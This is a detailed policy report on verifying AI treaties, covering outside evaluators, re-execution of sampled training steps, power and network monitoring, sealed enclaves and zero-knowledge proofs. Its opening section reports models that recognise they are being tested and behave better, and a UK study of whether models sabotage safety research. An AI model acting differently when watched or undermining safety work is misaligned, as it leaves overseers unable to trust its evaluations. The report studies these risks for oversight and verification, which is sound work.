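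Professional testers have already run into this problem. Ivanov, in *igor ivanov's shortform*, cites Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, in which Apollo said it could not properly judge the model's alignment (whether its aims fit its developers' intentions), partly because the model was aware of being tested. The British government's AI Security Institute now examines test awareness directly. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research, and measured how well the models could tell the simulation from real use.

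By September 2026, Apollo was arguing that even white-box tests of a finished model come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons:

1. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and a misaligned model could do harm there, for instance by corrupting the training of its successor.
2. The danger depends partly on the company's own precautions, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model.
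3. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

Only the third is about how deeply a tester can look into the model. An inspector with full access to the final weights would still know little about an incident two months earlier, or about whether anyone was reading the alerts.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) divides the case that a model has no hidden aims into four claims. The company must show that training did not reward the model for subverting its developers, that strong tests found no tendency to do so, that the model never tried to while working inside the company, and that monitors would notice the reasoning behind an attempt. To check the first claim, an evaluator has to study the training rewards. To check the third, the evaluator needs records of the model's work for staff, which may include the company's research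 plans. A competitor that already knows how to train large models may learn more from these records than from the weights.

### How much of the dispute is about different rules

Some people have supported both positions. Miles Brundage co-wrote the reports by Baker and by Harack, and his institute worked with Apollo on its May 2026 argument for white-box access. In September, Brundage, Casper and Robert Trager, another co-author of the Harack report, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asking companies to give outside evaluators the same access as highly privileged employees. They signed as individuals, and co-authors of a long report need not agree with all of it. Still, the overlap suggests that the two positions are compatible.

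Specifying which rule is being checked resolves much of the disagreement. Inspectors can count chips without white-box access, and Apollo's findings about test awareness do not make power readings less reliable. However, inspectors cannot establish a model's aims by counting chips. Baker and colleagues also distinguish between running a test confidentially and designing a good one. Their report is mostly about confidentiality, while Apollo's criticism is mostly about test design.

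Part of the conflict over secrecy also comes from treating white-box access as equivalent to handing over the weights. Evaluators could work out the weights if they took enough raw readings home. A layer of a model typically multiplies a list of numbers, *x*, by a table of weights, *W*, to give *y* = *Wx*. If each list has 10,000 numbers, someone who records 10,000 suitable pairs of *x* and *y* can calculate all 100 million weights in the table. But those pairs contain 200 million numbers, twice as many as the table, so a limit on outgoing data that stops people copying the weights would also stop this attack. Evaluators could study the readings on site and leave with a short report.

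Apollo Research also says that white-box access is compatible with protecting intellectual property. It suggests isolated rooms or computer systems for the most sensitive work, but leaves the technical details to further research. The claim is more convincing for weights than for methods, because people can remember methods. Apollo Research separately concedes that evaluators inspecting the later stages of training would need "access to some of the most sensitive IP in the world".

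Proposals still differ on who should decide what inspectors examine. In the sealed systems that Baker and colleagues mostly analyse, the parties agree on the tests in advance and little information comes out. The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to speak privately with staff, use the same tools as senior employees and publish their findings after limited redactions. An investigator looking for an unexpected problem needs some of that freedom, because nobody can write a test for the problem before it appears. OpenAI has agreed to a trial of this kind of work, in which six people from Apollo will spend four months inside the company, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

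A company that gives access to six evaluators it knows might well refuse it to inspectors from a rival state. An agreement could therefore give foreign inspectors chip counts, traffic records and results from sealed machines without letting them read any training code. If the agreement also banned models with hidden aims, someone would have to read that code, and the two governments would have to agree on who would do so.

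## How could a training run be checked without weights or code leaving the site?

Inspectors could pick small pieces of a training run at random and have a guarded machine repeat them, so they learn only whether the results match the company's records. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out how a treaty could use such checks. The proposal adapted proof of learning, a method for showing that a developer trained a particular model. Baker and colleagues later developed the scheme for rival states, and researchers tested several of its parts in 2026.

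### One run from start to finish

Suppose the company with 10,000 chips declares a training run of 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, just under the treaty's cap. At the rate assumed earlier, the run takes about 23 days. The check would go as follows:

1. The company saves a snapshot of the model every 200 seconds, which divides the run into 10,000 segments. A snapshot holds the weights and the running averages that the training software uses to adjust them. The company also keeps the code, the settings and the data for each segment.
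2. It calculates a commitment to each file, a fingerprint of perhaps 256 bits, and gives the fingerprints to the inspectors. From then on, it cannot change a file without the inspectors being able to tell.
3. The inspectors draw 300 segments at random.
4. The company loads the starting snapshot, code and data for each of these into a small cluster of chips that both sides guard. The cluster checks the files against the fingerprints, repeats the 200 seconds of training and compares the result with the company's next snapshot.
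5. The cluster reports "match" or "no match", and the two sides erase its memory.

The 300 segments make up 3 per cent of the run. A cluster of 500 chips working at the same efficiency would need about two weeks to repeat them. Shavit expected companies to accept an extra cost of 1 per cent much more readily than one of 20 per cent.

The inspectors have to pick segments at random after the company has made its commitments. If the company knew in advance which segments they would pick, it could run those honestly and invent the rest. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking scientists' training runs, uses random numbers that do not exist until after the commitment, such as a value from the next block on a public ledger.

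A fingerprint reveals nothing useful about a large file, but someone can work out the contents of a short file by guessing. If a training setting has only 1,000 plausible values, inspectors could fingerprint all of them and see which one matches. The company can prevent this by adding a long secret random number to each file before fingerprinting it.

Storage is a bigger problem. At 12 bytes per weight, 10,000 snapshots of a trillion-weight model fill 120 petabytes. Under *SciCheck*, the scientist commits to one stage of the run at a time, learns which segments the verifier has drawn for checking, and deletes the others. With a daily draw, the company in the example would hold about 5 petabytes of recent snapshots, plus the segments already drawn. However, inspectors who became suspicious a month later could not check the deleted segments.

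The cluster can be on the company's premises, so neither weights nor code has to leave. In the arrangement Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier supplies, secures and operates the chips, while the company controls the space around them. The company's guards block cables and radio signals, watch the screens and make sure nobody carries out a storage device. Scher and Thiergart call this kind of shared infrastructure "a tall order", partly because each side has to trust the equipment inside.

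### How many segments are enough

If a share *f* of the segments is false and inspectors check *n* of them, their chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 1 per cent of segments are false, 300 checks have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The length of the run hardly matters. Even with a million segments, 300 checks would give about the same chance if 1 per cent were false.

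How large *f* would be depends on the violation. Suppose the company secretly trains a model up to the cap and covers the missing chip time with invented records of other work. The hidden run takes 7.9 per cent of a year's chip time at one site. If inspectors sample from all the declared work, in pieces of equal chip time, they need surprisingly few checks:

| What the company hides | Share of records that are false | Checks for a 95 per cent chance |
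|---|---|---|
| A run at the cap, at one site over a year | 7.9 per cent | About 40 |
| The same run, spread over ten sites | 0.79 per cent | About 380 |
| A much smaller run | 0.1 per cent | About 3,000 |

These figures assume that the draw is random, that the records cover all the chip time, and that a false segment always fails the test. If only half of the false segments fail, the chance that 300 checks catch a company that has falsified 1 per cent of its records falls from 95 to 78 per cent.

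Shavit's own plan relied more on the chips themselves. Software built into each chip would fingerprint the weights in its memory at random moments, and inspectors would visit a sample of chips to collect the fingerprints. The company would then have to produce a training record that explained each one. Assuming 10 million chips worldwide, Shavit estimated that inspectors would need to make about 232,000 chip checks a year to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations anywhere in the world within 30 days of its end. At 1,000 checks each, that would take about 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the IAEA had in 2021. Baker and colleagues relied more on separate devices, because the security features built into existing chips are difficult to trust and often impossible to repair.

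### What 300 answers can reveal

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so 300 answers carry at most 300 bits. A one-terabyte model contains about eight trillion bits. Even if the inspectors had rigged the comparison program to reveal the weights through its answers, extracting them all at 300 answers a day would take 73 million years.

The company would also notice a program that leaked weights through its results, because about half of them would be "no match", whereas an honest company expects a match almost every time. If the company may halt the audit and examine the program after a second "no match", an audit that ends normally has only 301 possible results (no mismatches, or one mismatch in any of 300 places), which can convey about 8 bits.

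Algorithmic secrets are less safe, because 300 bits, or 37 bytes, can hold about a third of the sentence about the order of mathematics problems in the earlier example. A rigged comparison program could use just one bit to reveal to a rival whether the training code used a particular method, by reporting "no match" whenever it did. The company therefore has to examine the program before anyone runs it.

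The 300-bit limit also holds only if nothing besides the answers gets out. If inspectors could choose among 1,000 distinguishable moments to release each answer, the timing would add about 10 bits per answer, so the cluster should release all its answers on a fixed schedule. A disputed result could reveal much more, because the two sides might have to examine the code to find out what went wrong.

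### False records that pass the test

Re-execution shows that a record is consistent, but a company could forge a consistent record of training that never took place. Baker and colleagues therefore want more tests to rule out forgeries.

A company might cheat by attaching the later part of a forbidden run to the beginning of an innocent one. Every segment would repeat correctly except the one at the join, and randomly checking 300 of 10,000 segments would have only a 3 per cent chance of including it. It works better to run a test that needs little computation on every segment, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights.

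The company could also write training code that doesn't train anything, but copies finished weights out of a file disguised as data. The cluster would run it and get exactly the declared result. To prevent this, software could check that the code has the normal structure of a training program, which measures the model's errors and works out a small adjustment to each weight.

A third evasion, especially relevant to a cap on training, is to report one long run as several short ones, each below the limit, by presenting a half-trained model as a fresh start. Shavit proposes requiring every run to begin with random weights that anyone can regenerate from a short number. Inspectors could similarly require a random order for the training data, so that the company cannot arrange the data to produce a chosen result. Requiring a data order doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which the model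 practises tasks and learns from its own attempts, because much of the data doesn't exist until the run is under way.

Nobody has proved that such tests would stop every forgery. Researchers broke early versions of proof of learning, and Shavit left designing a secure version for treaties as an open problem. A treaty needs more protection than an ownership dispute, since a state might spend more computing power on the forgery than on the original training. In 2025 Baker and colleagues still could not say which combination of tests would be enough.

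Inspectors have an advantage because the company must commit to its records before it knows how inspectors will test them. Shavit suggests that inspectors keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does. But a company cannot be sure that tests it has never seen will leak nothing. It might agree to run them if the cluster combined all the results into a single answer, though inspectors would then know less about what had failed.

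### When honest runs do not match

Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a chip keeps seven digits. If it adds 0.4 to 1,000,000 and then adds another 0.4, it rounds down both times and ends with 1,000,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds up to 1,000,001. A training run involves an enormous number of additions spread over thousands of chips, and their order may change when the run is repeated. The resulting differences grow as training continues.

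The cluster therefore has to accept a result that is close enough to the declared one. *SciCheck* compares the discrepancy with the distance the weights moved during the segment. If the weights moved 100 units and the repeated run ended half a unit away from the declared result, the discrepancy would be 0.5 per cent. Short segments help because the differences have less time to grow.

Choosing the tolerance is difficult because the cluster checks many segments. If each segment from an honest company has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, the company has a 95 per cent chance of failing at least one of 300 checks. To reduce that to 5 per cent, each segment's chance of failing must be only about 1 in 5,800. A looser tolerance achieves this but makes cheating harder to detect.

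The differences are larger if the inspectors bring another type of chip, which they might prefer if they distrust the company's supplier. *OVIG* (2026) describes a test that tolerates such variation, with a separate limit for each segment length. Its security analysis doesn't cover attacks on the optimizer state, the running averages that are part of every snapshot. A company could try to hide false updates in those averages.

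Much of a data centre's declared work is serving customers. Checking that work needs a different comparison, because a model's output is usually partly random. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 runs, even with random choice turned off. In the paper's own method, the company and the verifier start from the same random number. More than 98 per cent of the tokens then match exactly, and the verifier scores the others by how much higher its copy of the model rated a different token.

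With 300 tokens, this method could distinguish almost perfectly between a model and a copy compressed to four bits per weight. Checking an answer is also faster than generating it, because the verifier can process the whole answer at once. Karvonen and colleagues found it harder to detect a slight change in how randomly one model chose its words when the honest outputs used for comparison came from two types of chip. Their method is the most practical of these tests so far, but it doesn't cover training.

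### Finding work that nobody declared

Inspectors cannot choose a segment to check if the company left it out of its records. They could look for undeclared work using power meters, network taps and the chips' memory.

Power meters are attractive because every operation uses energy, but the amount varies widely. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured between 0.8 and 19.5 trillionths of a joule per operation on an Nvidia A100 chip, depending mainly on the number format. A company could do its declared work with little energy, claim that the work needed more, and use the difference for hidden work.

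In the worst case calculated, declared work takes 42 per cent of the chip's capacity, and the company uses the other 58 per cent for hidden work in a format that runs twice as fast. The hidden work then equals 116 per cent of what the chip could do in the declared format, and the meter cannot rule it out. A real company might not reach this upper limit, but one constructed schedule still hid 41 per cent.

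With the tightest extra restrictions considered, including re-running the declared work under known conditions, the limit falls to 5.9 per cent. That is a large improvement, but if the same figure applied to the peak capacity of the company's 10,000 chips, hidden work could still reach the example's cap in about six and a half months.

A detailed recording of the current can also show what kind of work a chip is doing. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one H200 chip and trained software on the normal pattern of the chip's declared work. The software detected all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson hid among customer requests, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would have more than 1,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would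 need to combine readings or wait for more evidence.

The weak point is the reference recording of normal work. Kimpson found that slipping 90 seconds of training into a 28-minute recording could make the software miss one kind of hidden training completely, without causing extra false alarms that would warn inspectors. Inspectors would therefore have to watch closely while the company made the recording. The experiment used a small model of 168 million weights, and nobody tried to adapt the hidden training to the detector.

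Sensors can themselves expose secrets. Kimpson and colleagues cite research in which observers worked out a model's architecture from a chip's magnetic emissions. A company would therefore have good reason to keep detailed readings inside the guarded cluster and release only the conclusion drawn from them.

Network taps record what chips send to each other, which inspectors can compare with the company's snapshots. Baker and colleagues estimate that one tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so taps would have to keep only random samples. Taps between individual chips would show the most, but manufacturers would have to redesign some of their most advanced components to fit them. Taps between servers are easier to install but show less. Even with good recordings, nobody yet knows how to prove from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared code.

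A tap is simpler to build where the data centre connects to the outside world, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* places its device there. The fingerprints reach the inspectors through an optical fibre. A passive splitter on the fibre sends a copy of the same light to the company, so the company can confirm that nothing else is leaving. The device also rewrites the parts of each message that a company could use to smuggle out data, and changes the timing of messages for the same reason. If 0.1 per cent of the records are false and the inspectors later check 3,200 of them, they have a 96 per cent chance of finding a false one.

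The tap would make it hard to send a secret model's finished weights out of the building, but it would not stop a company from training the model there. Guards would still have to watch for people carrying drives out. The tap is only a design so far, though a small team might be able to build a demonstration version in a few months.

Inspectors could also test whether a chip's memory holds anything undeclared. They would send it enough random numbers to fill the memory and ask for all of them back. Random numbers cannot be compressed, so a chip that returned every one would have had no room for a hidden model. The test works only if the chip cannot quickly fetch the numbers from storage elsewhere. To resume a secret run afterwards, a company would have to reload it, possibly past a network tap. The same procedure could reassure the company that no weights remain in the guarded cluster after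 a check.

### What people have built

The largest published test of re-execution in training comes from an academic paper, *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026). It describes software meant to let researchers prove what data they used. The software records a compact fingerprint after every training step and repeats a random selection of steps. Liu and Sharma tested it on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, including runs across several machines. For the 2-billion-weight model, it increased training time by at most 19 per cent and memory use by at most 11 per cent.

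This is good evidence that continuous recording can work on real training runs, but a trillion-weight model is 500 times larger. The overhead is also close to the 20 per cent that Shavit thought companies would resist. Liu and Sharma assume that the person being checked cannot copy or alter a disguised program running on their own computer, but a state with skilled hackers might well be able to.

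Two companies are building pilots for use in treaties. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, from the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes a re-execution system that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of H200 chips. Amodo is also working on traffic fingerprints, power analysis and memory wiping. It hosted the chip in Kimpson's experiment, the most direct published result from this work. No results from the complete pilot appear to be public yet.

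The start-up Lucid Computing is focusing on attempts to break such systems. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a first set-up with two servers of eight H100 chips each, which Lucid will test against three claims, including one about where the computing takes place. The research institute that hosts the servers runs a government-funded red team, which tries to defeat the system. The team writes its own test plan without showing it to Lucid in advance, and has agreed to publish the results even if the system fails. A good result should therefore be more convincing than one from a company testing its own product, but the red team does not appear to have published any results so far.

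Other proposals are still only designs. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* combines taps, commitments, random draws and an isolated cluster into one design, and *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* includes a request for readers to look for flaws in the design before anyone tries to break it in a laboratory. Researchers who want to test their own equipment can apply for free space at a data centre in Sunnyvale, California, if they promise to publish what they find. The site has one cabinet installed and no guaranteed AI chips, according to Lucid Computing's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide*.

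## Can sealed hardware or mathematical proofs replace an inspector's view?

A cluster that both sides guard needs space, staff and chips that each side accepts. Two other methods might need less guarding. A sealed part of a chip can run an agreed test and release only the result, or the company can produce a mathematical proof that a particular model gave a particular answer. Researchers used both methods on large models in 2026, but sealed chips require trust in their maker, and the proofs cover much less than inspectors would want to know.

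### A secret test for a secret model

Suppose inspectors want to ask the company's model 1,000 questions about biological weapons without letting the company see them. The company could train the model to refuse exactly those questions, and the questions might reveal what a government knows about such weapons. The worry about training is realistic. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites research that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked test questions.

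A trusted execution environment, or enclave, could keep the questions from the company and the weights from the inspectors. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign messages. It also publishes certificates that let anyone confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip. A test would then go as follows:

1. The two sides agree on the software. It has no remote login and no way to send out anything except the agreed result.
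2. As the software loads, the chip takes a fingerprint of each layer, from the start-up code to the test program. This is called measurement.
3. The chip signs the fingerprints. This signed report, called an attestation, includes a random number from the side that asked for it, which shows that the report is new, and a public key that the enclave has just created.
4. Each side compares the fingerprints with those it expects. It can work these out by building the same software from the published source code.
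5. The company encrypts its weights so that only this enclave can read them, and the inspectors do the same with their questions.
6. The enclave runs the test, releases the result and shuts down, which destroys the key to its memory.

Neither side can rebuild the lowest layers of software, because the chip's manufacturer keeps them secret. Trask and colleagues point out that these layers are the same for every user, so a data centre's operator cannot install a special version to target one victim. The manufacturer could still have put a weakness in every copy.

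The company's code for running the model may also contain algorithmic secrets. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code if a program can confirm that the hidden parts use only approved functions, such as adding or multiplying tables of numbers. None of these functions can send data out, but hidden code could still cheat in the test, for instance by steering the model towards refusing any question that mentions a virus. MIRI suggests requiring the same code and weights in the test as in training or deployment. The company's customers would then get the same refusals, which would discourage this kind of cheating.

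The two sides also have to decide what leaves the enclave. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), the enclave publishes one combined score with fingerprints of the model and the test. A single score reveals little, but nobody can use it to check whether the program misjudged a borderline answer. Human experts could check this if they received the full answers, but those answers could also help someone copy the model through distillation.

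### From GPT-2 to Gemini

The first trial used nothing secret. In 2024, OpenMined, an American non-profit that develops software for such tests, ran it with Anthropic and staff from the British government's AI Safety Institute. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes how Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an openly available model that was already five years old, instead of one of its own. The test had five questions.

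In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge built a prototype that ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, inside an enclave. The enclave could not use a graphics chip, so it produced fewer than two tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics chip. The cost per 100,000 tokens was $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a similar processor without the enclave, and $0.12 on the graphics chip. Moving from the graphics chip to the processor therefore raised the cost about 22-fold, and adding the enclave slightly more than doubled it again. The team also had to compress the model to fit, and it answered 51.4 per cent of questions correctly on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed version.

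Newer hardware has removed most of this penalty. In 2026, Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, in an enclave on eight Nvidia H200 chips. The enclave slowed ordinary use by about 7 per cent, according to *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026). McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which supplied the platform and sells such services.

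Pour Demain also tested tools that read the model's internal activity, which auditors want for white-box access. With these tools running, work inside the enclave was about 33 per cent slower than the same work outside it. Normally, the main processor sends the graphics chips one instruction per token, and the chips replay a recorded sequence of steps. The tools require the processor to issue every step separately, and the enclave has to encrypt all of that traffic. The slowdown is small compared with the benefit of a white-box test in which nobody receives the weights.

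In August 2026, Google announced the first such test in which both sides had real secrets to protect. Two outside organisations put unpublished questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models, in an enclave on Nvidia H100 hardware. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the testers as Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, an American research institute. Google could not see the questions or the answers, and the testers could not see the weights. AVERI's staff decrypted the answers and graded them by hand, so in this case the full answers did leave the enclave.

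Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, give no scores from the pilot. They take their figure for the slowdown, less than 5 per cent, from a 2023 article by Nvidia. They acknowledge gaps in the sealing. Removing Google's proprietary functions from the model's code would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Google's own service also signed and verified the attestation. Legal agreements and code review had replaced computing speed as the hardest part. An inspection treaty could settle some legal questions in advance, but rivals would probably argue about the code for longer than these partners did.

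The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has signed a research agreement with OpenMined on evaluations in which the models, data or tests are confidential, according to NIST's *Announcement*.

### Turning an answer into a proof

A zero-knowledge proof could show which model produced an answer without requiring anyone to trust a chip. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype it had built with researchers at MIT, the Swiss university EPFL and the company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify "AI pacing requirements".

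The company first publishes a commitment to its weights. Proofs need equations that hold exactly, but AI chips round their results. The company therefore makes a close copy of the model that uses only whole numbers. When the copy answers a question, the company's computer records every intermediate number. It commits to this record and then has to show that each number follows from the earlier ones and the committed weights.

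Checking all of these numbers would take as long as running the model, so the proof turns them into curves. For example, a record of the numbers 3, 5 and 7 lies on the line *y* = 2*x* + 1 at *x* = 1, 2 and 3. If a cheat changes the last number to 8, the simplest curve through the points becomes *y* = *x*²/2 + *x*/2 + 2. At *x* = 100, the line gives 201 and the curve gives 5,052. One false number changes the curve almost everywhere, so a check at one random point will probably detect it.

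Two different curves through *d* points each can agree at no more than *d* − 1 places. If the record has a million numbers and the verifier can choose from 2<sup>124</sup> points, a false record has less than one chance in 10<sup>31</sup> of passing. The company must commit to the record before it learns the point. In practice, its computer derives the point from the commitment, so nobody has to be present to choose one. To keep the weights secret, the computer also mixes random numbers into the few values it reveals.

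Until recently, proving a model's run was far too slow. A system from 2024 needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for Llama 4 Maverick, the 400-billion-weight Meta model that Anthropic used, took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about nine seconds at its average speed. The table compares it with another new system, described in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026). Each figure is for one graphics chip, but the two systems ran on different types.

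| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights, of which about 17 billion are active per token | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion weights |
| Proving speed | About 110 tokens a second | About 44 tokens a second |
| Cost compared with running the model | 72–94 times | 41–50 times |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Size of proof | 19 megabytes for 1,024 tokens | 141 megabytes for 4,096 tokens |
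| Time to check | 17 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights? | Yes | No, they would leak after about 20,000 proofs |
| What it checks by default | One token | The whole answer, including random choices |

FlashProve also needs 39 minutes to commit to a model's weights. It does this once per model, and the commitment is then good for about 16 million requests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*).

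Proofs take too much computation for a company to prove everything it does. If its 10,000 chips served customers all day, proving every answer would take at least 720,000 more chips. But inspectors could ask for proofs of a random sample. As with training records, 300 would usually be enough to catch a company if one answer in 100 came from an unapproved model. One H100 could produce 300 full-length FlashProve proofs in about 47 minutes. Sampling therefore makes the computation manageable for a model of this size, provided the company has committed to its answers before the sample is drawn.

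Proving training is much less feasible. Neither system covers it, and if a proof took 72 times as much computation as the training itself, proving the 23-day run in the earlier example would occupy all of the company's chips for about four and a half years.

### What the proof leaves open

A proof that the committed model gave an answer doesn't show that the answer or the model is safe, or that the company has no other model. The company could supply such a proof for every answer it sells and still train a forbidden model on other chips in the same building, so inspectors would still have to account for the chips.

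A proof also doesn't hide the inspectors' questions from the company, which has to run the model on them to make the proof. Inspectors would still need an enclave or a guarded cluster for the secret test on biological weapons. They could then use proofs to check that customers were getting the model that had passed.

Linking the test to the proofs takes some care because the proofs cover a whole-number copy of the model, and that copy's fingerprint differs from the original's. For compressed models, Schnabl and colleagues propose that an enclave make the smaller copy and attest that it came from the original. The same step could produce the whole-number copy for the proofs.

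FlashProve's whole-number copy of Maverick also behaves differently from the ordinary model. According to Solberg, the two ranked different next tokens highest at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of test text and 9.4 per cent in another. If the differences were independent, only about 3 per cent of 50-token answers would match completely, even at the lower rate. An honest company would have to serve customers the copy or persuade inspectors to accept near matches. FlashProve has an optional mode that checks every token by a looser standard, but this also gives a dishonest company more room to change the answers.

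*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes checking random parts of the calculation that the ordinary model performs, allowing for rounding. Under the default settings, a company could skip the work or replace the tokens for just under half of the calculation and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10 per cent would raise the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the computation required about 6.6 times. The largest complete proof Song reports in detail is for a model with only 0.6 billion weights, and it took 450 seconds on a graphics chip. Song also explains that a proof shows that the provider holds a valid record of the calculation, but not which chip performed it. Inspectors therefore couldn't use it to learn what a given rack of chips had been doing.

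The software could also have faults. Anthropic's team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm that FlashProve's protocol rejects false claims and hides the weights. Pogorelec notes that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. Lean covers a slow version of the program that checks FlashProve's proofs, but not the program that makes them. This leaves more of the risk with the company, since a fault in that program could expose its weights.

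### When a rival makes the chips

Trask and colleagues explain that an enclave is secure if the data centre's operator and the chip's manufacturer would not conspire against the user. That assumption is fair when a research institute tests a commercial model, but much weaker between rival states, because a government may be able to order both companies to cooperate. Google's pilot used an Intel processor and an Nvidia graphics chip in Google's own cloud. A Chinese inspector would have to believe that none of the three companies would help the American government fake a result. American inspectors would have the same problem with Chinese chips in a Chinese data centre.

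The host also has the machine in its own building. Encryption should protect an enclave's memory even from someone who opens the case, but researchers with physical access have broken commercial enclaves. A state could give a laboratory months to do the same. MIRI warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract a chip's private key. The attacker could then sign a false attestation that makes an ordinary computer look like a sealed enclave. A host could use such a fake to read the inspectors' questions, or inspectors could use one to copy a company's weights.

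Using chips from several manufacturers guards against false results but makes the weights more likely to leak. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on different makers' enclaves, so that each side can rely on the one it trusts. If each of three makers has an independent 10 per cent chance of being compromised, the chance that all three give false results is 0.1 per cent. But the weights have to go into all three enclaves, so the chance that at least one leaks them is 27 per cent. A company would be wise to refuse such a test for its best model.

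Zero-knowledge proofs reduce the need to trust the company's hardware. FlashProve's checking program needs no graphics chip, so inspectors could take a proof home and check it on a computer built in their own country. The company could make the proof on any hardware, since a faulty or rigged chip could not get a false proof accepted. However, inspectors would need the customers' questions and answers to check the proof, which would put customers' privacy at risk unless the checking was done inside the site.

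### Building equipment that both sides accept

For work that needs a trusted machine, Baker and colleagues distinguish between improving the AI chips and attaching separate devices to them. Security features inside the chips could give the most detailed view of what the chips did, but the verifier may distrust the supplier. A government that buys chips from a rival could also fear that the features would let the rival switch them off. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any shutdown used for enforcement.

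They recommend open designs for the security parts of a chip, which experts from both sides could examine. The two sides would then have to confirm that the factory had followed the design. In principle, they could scan a finished chip's circuits and compare them with the design, but Baker and colleagues list automating this as an unsolved research problem.

If such a method existed, the random selection proposed for warhead detectors could work for a small cluster. Suppose the two sides need 16 chips, enough to hold the trillion-weight model. They buy 316, draw 16 at random for the cluster and scan the other 300, though scanning would probably destroy them. If the manufacturer has rigged one chip, that chip has about a 5 per cent chance of ending up in the cluster. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, the 300 scanned chips would cost $9 million, which two governments could easily afford. They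 could not do this for every chip in a large data centre. Random selection also would not keep out a flaw in the shared design, because all 316 chips would have it.

Separate devices, such as network taps and power sensors, are a more promising start. They can be added to existing chips, and their makers can design them for security instead of speed. MIRI similarly argues for attaching a small second computer to each AI chip to monitor it, since a computer with a simpler task would be easier to secure. Both sides could examine such a device before it is installed and after it is removed. But a tap only collects data, which must still be analysed on a trusted machine.

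That machine could be the guarded cluster described earlier. The verifier can trust the results because it supplied the chips, and even a chip built to steal weights could not send them past the company's guards. The company should keep or destroy the chips afterwards in case they stored something. Sealed hardware would then be a second layer of protection behind the guards.

Little of this equipment is ready for use between rivals. Even tamper-proof server cases were still an open challenge in 2025, according to Baker and colleagues. The enclave pilots since then are good evidence that two organisations can run a confidential test at a reasonable speed. That evidence applies poorly to hostile states, because Google and its testers all wanted the pilot to succeed, and Trask and colleagues describe no attempt to break into the enclave.

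## What would a confidentiality annex for AI have to say?

Even with equipment that both sides accept, an AI agreement would have to settle who may read the training code, what inspectors may write down and who pays if the weights leak. The Chemical Weapons Convention's Confidentiality Annex covers such questions, and an AI agreement could reuse much of its text. A few other published texts supply useful terms. Clauses below without a cited source are inferred from how earlier inspections worked, and negotiators might reasonably choose differently.

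### What existing texts provide

The most detailed draft for AI is probably MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and put those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> under supervision. Before a supervised run, an international technical body would have to see all the training code and data. Its staff would read them at the site or through an approved secure system, and a log would record who had seen what. Inspectors could not take away data or storage devices.

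Other articles weaken these protections. The developer must give the technical body snapshots of the model on request, including the finished version. The body must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. But a later article gives states no access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. The draft therefore leaves open whether a snapshot of an American model would have to be sent to China.

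Under an earlier version, Article IV in *If Anyone Builds It*, the inspecting body would keep information about declared runs to itself unless it found a violation. That would protect companies better, but each government would have to trust the body's judgement. In its newer draft, MIRI assumes that the two powers will insist on doing their own analysis, which is probably realistic.

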